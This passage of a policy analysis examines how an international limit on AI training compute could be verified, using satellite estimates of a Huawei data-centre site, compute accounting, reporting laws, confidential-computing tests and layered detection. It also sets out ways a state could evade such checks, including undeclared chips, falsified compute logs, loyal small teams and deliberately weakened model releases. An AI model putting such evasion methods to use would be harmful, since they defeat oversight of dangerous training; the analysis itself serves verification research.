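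The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. Those in the north had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, so Cottier and Bye left them out. The four remaining buildings had a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three of them appeared to be running. In one image, for example, the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips each building probably contained, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000 H100s.

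Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site's database entry, gives the same capacity as 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second. At 35% utilisation, the site could perform this many operations in 100 days:

1.6 × 10^20 × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 4.8 × 10^26

The estimated hardware would pass a ceiling of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. For an upper bound, a verifier should use the top of the range, 141,000 H100s, which raises the 100-day figure to 8.4 × 10^26. The entry is for operations on 8-bit numbers, and an H100 performs about half as many per second on 16-bit numbers, so an agreement would have to specify which kind it counts.

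The entry also gives the date each building opened. Between June 2025, when the first one opened, and November 6, 2026, the site could have performed about 10^27 operations in total, a figure that can be calculated without seeing any model trained there.

An upper bound for one site leaves out every chip located elsewhere, so it is not an upper bound for the state. Horinger had received only about 11% of the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold. Huawei's total sales of that chip up to March 2026 are equivalent to roughly 690,000 H100s, more than eight times Horinger's capacity, and China also has chips from other makers.

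Adding up all known sites doesn't give a complete total. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Some of Amazon's data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Even when Epoch AI knows a site's capacity, it often doesn't know who uses the site. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

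Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also treats satellite images as one tool among several for monitoring an agreement.

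### State X's upper bound

Suppose State X has declared 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about the same as an H100. Inspectors confirm that the chips had been in use for 100 days when the disputed model came out. At 35% utilisation, the largest training run they could have completed is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

The released model proved only that State X used at least 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. State X could therefore have used anywhere from about 1/800 of the ceiling to three times the ceiling, so neither it nor its accuser can settle the argument with these two figures.

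Inspectors can narrow the range by finding out what else the chips were used for. If they verify that 70% of the capacity went to other work, such as serving customers, only 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP remains on the declared chips, too little to have broken the limit. In that case, State X's engineers either trained the model legally, as they said, or used chips that State X never declared.

This conclusion has a small margin of safety, and it depends on the figure for utilisation. Large training runs can reach 50% of peak speed, and chips run faster if the developer uses 8-bit numbers:

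| Assumption about the declared chips | Maximum in 100 days | Left after verifying 70% | Share to verify to rule out a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% utilisation | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 67% |
| 50% utilisation | 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 77% |
| 35% utilisation, twice the speed with 8-bit numbers | 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 83% |

Inspectors should therefore measure the utilisation themselves or verify well over 70% of the capacity.

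Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. State X could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days with about 33,000 of them, or in a year with about 9,000. At up to 700 watts each, 9,000 H100s draw around 6 megawatts, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss data centres under 100 megawatts. If State X could also use the unverified 30% of its declared capacity for the same run, about 3,000 undeclared chips would be enough to cross the ceiling in 100 days.

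Scher and Thiergart call the method behind the 70% figure compute accounting. State X keeps a log of what its chips do, and inspectors check it, for example by re-running some of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. To make room for an illegal run on its declared chips, State X would have to falsify about 4% of the log entries in the verified part. If the entries were of equal size, inspectors who re-ran 100 at random would have a 99% chance of picking at least one false entry. They would still have to recognise it as false, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to set up a data centre that both sides trust.

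Another of their proposals would limit how much data can pass between small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still run a model for customers, but couldn't exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a large model efficiently. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see State X's code.

### Signs that a hidden model is in use

State X could only have trained models that its hardware allowed. If it secretly trained a stronger model, it may also leave evidence when it uses that model.

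If State X produced a series of scientific results that its public models couldn't reproduce, even with plenty of computing power, that would suggest it has a better model that it hasn't released. But its human researchers may have supplied the key ideas, and a model specialised in one field could produce impressive results there without an unusually large training run.

Cyber operations could also reveal a hidden model, as the breach at Hugging Face revealed one of OpenAI's. If attackers exploited dozens of previously unknown software flaws within a few days, they probably had help from a strong model. But they might have used a public or stolen foreign model, and investigators may blame the wrong state. Victims also can't easily tell whether a model found the flaws that week or people had collected them over several years.

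Computing power that no known product accounts for would show that State X had room for a secret training run. But a lot of legitimate computing is also hard to trace. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attributes about 32% of China's AI computing to surveillance, military-adjacent systems, recommendation algorithms and unknown uses. Of this share, it estimates that government surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial systems make up the equivalent of 45,000 H100s. In a single cluster at 35% utilisation, these could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

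That would be enough to break State X's ceiling, but it is no evidence that anyone did. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so an inspector who assumed that every unexplained cluster was used for a secret training run would usually be wrong.

People can reveal things that satellite images can't, such as a cluster's purpose or a model's existence. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relies on people familiar with the company's plans. If they are right and DeepSeek builds the cluster as planned, it will have far more computing power than outsiders could infer from its current models.

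Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses the company's computing infrastructure in unusual detail. The transcript still leaves open what DeepSeek could realistically do with its reported resources and how to interpret Liang's comparison of Huawei's hardware with Nvidia's. A leaked chip count provides only one of the four quantities in the upper bound.

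Senior defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, and an agreement could encourage people to come forward sooner. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whistleblower programs are fairly simple and ready to use, but their success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Staff interviews work only if those involved can't lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies can act without State X's consent, but other governments may find it hard to check what they report. A source may also exaggerate, or work for someone who wants State X to look guilty.

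All this evidence is better for showing that a hidden model exists than for showing how much compute it took to train. A model trained above the ceiling could leave the same traces as a legal model that State X was holding back.

### What developers must report about internal models

An agreement could require developers to declare the models they keep internal. Some laws already require AI companies to report on the risks of such models, though not to foreign governments.

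California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model to others, but not when they only use it internally. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

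New York's RAISE Act has very similar rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a company needs the state's approval to use a different reporting schedule. The act covers only people and nongovernmental organisations, so a government that trained its own model would not have to report anything.

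The European Union's rules are less clear about internal models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that developers must give regulators a detailed report on a powerful model when they place it on the market. For a model that stays internal, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must also describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. Lawyers could still argue about when internal use counts as placing a model on the market.

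Kwon and Casper find that all of these rules leave room for internal models to escape oversight. California and New York require large developers to review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Companies also largely decide for themselves when they have changed a model enough to report it again. This weakens oversight of internal models because a company can keep training them and connecting them to new tools without releasing a new version.

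Regulators in California and New York receive summaries instead of test data, and neither state's law gives them an independent way to check what a company writes. More fundamentally, a regulator may need to know a model's training compute or use to establish that a law applies, but can't demand those details until it has established that. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work inside the plants and see monitoring data in real time.

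Quarterly reports can also miss a model that is withheld only briefly. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and a period that short could easily fall between two reports. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, long enough that at least one report would have been due. A state that wanted to hide a model for a year would have to leave it out of several reports.

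The 10^26 threshold also excludes many strong models. If McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that, California's law does not count them as frontier models. For the models it does cover, the law does not require transparency reports to include the amount of training compute.

A rival government would learn very little even from complete and honest reports. California restricts the summaries on internal use to officials who need them and exempts them from its public records law. New York's regulator may share such summaries with other government bodies but has no duty to inform foreign ones. California protects certain employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities, but the protection doesn't mention foreign inspectors. And if State X's own government ordered the secret training, it already knows about the training and has good reason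 to withhold the reports.

An agreement could require each government to pass such reports to an international verifier. A violator might lie, but a specific declaration would give inspectors something to disprove. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests another benefit. A government should normally learn about a violation on its territory before foreigners do, so if it failed to report one, the other parties would have reason to suspect it was involved.

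### Testing an internal model under secure conditions

State X is unlikely to hand its best internal model to foreign testers, who might copy it. The testers don't want State X to see their questions in advance and train the model to answer them.

Confidential computing could protect both State X's model and the testers' questions. State X encrypts its model, and the testers encrypt their questions. Both sides inspect and agree on the program that will run the test. The chip's security features then unlock the model and the questions for that program alone, and a digital signature confirms that the results came from it. The program might report only a pass or a fail, so that testers learn little else about the model.

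Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. All the participants wanted it to work. But a state that controlled the building and the chips could attack the hardware directly, and current designs may not withstand such an attack. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies.

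If the hardware were secure, this kind of test would do much to solve the problem of weakened releases, because testers could put the same questions to the public and internal versions and measure the release gap directly.

The remaining difficulty is that State X chooses which model to load. According to Scher and Thiergart, secure hardware could establish that the tested model has the same code and weights as one that State X uses or has trained. That wouldn't rule out a stronger model, so inspectors also need a complete list of State X's training runs. Chips could in principle sign a record of every job and prevent State X from deleting it, but nobody has yet made such a system secure enough for rival governments to rely on.

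To show that the tested model is its strongest, State X would therefore have to account for nearly all its computing power. In the example, up to 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP remains unexplained. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, State X used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its released model, so it could legally have used 30 times as much to train a secret model on the declared chips. The inspectors have answered the accusation for the declared chips, but they can't assure the third government that it has seen State X's best model.

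### When test results should lead to an inquiry

A highly capable released model can justify an inquiry, but a weak one does not prove that the state is complying. An agreement could let any party request an inquiry when a released model performs as well as one known to have been trained with more compute than the ceiling allows. State X's model would qualify. The request would not be a finding of guilt, because a state with efficient methods can reach that capability without exceeding the ceiling.

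*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists responses to ambiguous evidence, from mild to severe. A verifier could ask for clarification, conduct a focused investigation, or demand more intrusive checks for a narrow purpose. If these failed, it could demand a temporary halt at particular data centres or impose partial penalties. State X's test scores would justify asking for the number of parameters and training tokens, and perhaps for the chip logs, but would not justify sanctions.

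Routine inspections, including chip counts and compute accounting, should follow the same schedule however a state's released models score. If a verifier inspected only states with impressive public models, a violator could avoid inspection by releasing mediocre ones. A fixed schedule would also reduce the pressure on honest developers to withhold strong models, because withholding one would not spare them an inspection.

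### False alarms and missed violations

A false alarm can expose an honest company's trade secrets and damage trust between governments, while a missed violation can leave a state with a dangerous model that nobody can take away. Governments will disagree about which is worse, and those whose companies face the most inspections will probably worry more about false alarms. A graduated response helps because a false alarm does much less harm if it leads only to a request for documents.

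*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

As a hypothetical example of how these layers could work together, suppose a verifier reviews 1,000 AI programs, 30 of which have broken the agreement. Each layer has a 30% chance of flagging a violator and a 5% chance of flagging an honest program, and the layers err independently.

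| Layers that must raise an alarm | Violators flagged, out of 30 | Honest programs flagged, out of 970 | Share of flagged programs that are violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 26 | 257 | 9% |
| At least two | 17 | 32 | 35% |
| At least three | 8 | 2 | 78% |

No single layer catches even a third of the violators, but together the six flag 26 out of 30. About ten of every eleven flagged programs are honest, so a single alarm justifies asking questions but not imposing penalties. If the verifier acted only after three alarms, it would rarely accuse an honest program but would miss most violators.

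Real layers would be less independent than this. If State X kept its secret team small and loyal, it would defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews. Two intelligence agencies might also rely on the same source without knowing it, in which case their reports should count as one alarm.

A government that has paid for six kinds of checks may trust a clean result more than it should, so adding weak evidence could do more harm than good. This is a particular risk with released models, where a low score is easy to mistake for good news. The risk is a reason to state what each check can detect. It would justify dropping a check only if officials kept misreading the results.

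Tests of released models would supplement the six layers, and would add more when fewer of those layers are in place. If the tests had a 10% chance of exposing a violator, they would raise the chance of at least one alarm from 30% to 37% when added to a single layer, but only from 88% to 89% when added to all six. In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judged that determined states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress on them, and that the layers involving people could offer some assurance with little preparation. Tests of released models need even less preparation, so they would be most useful in an agreement's early years, before the stronger checks are ready.
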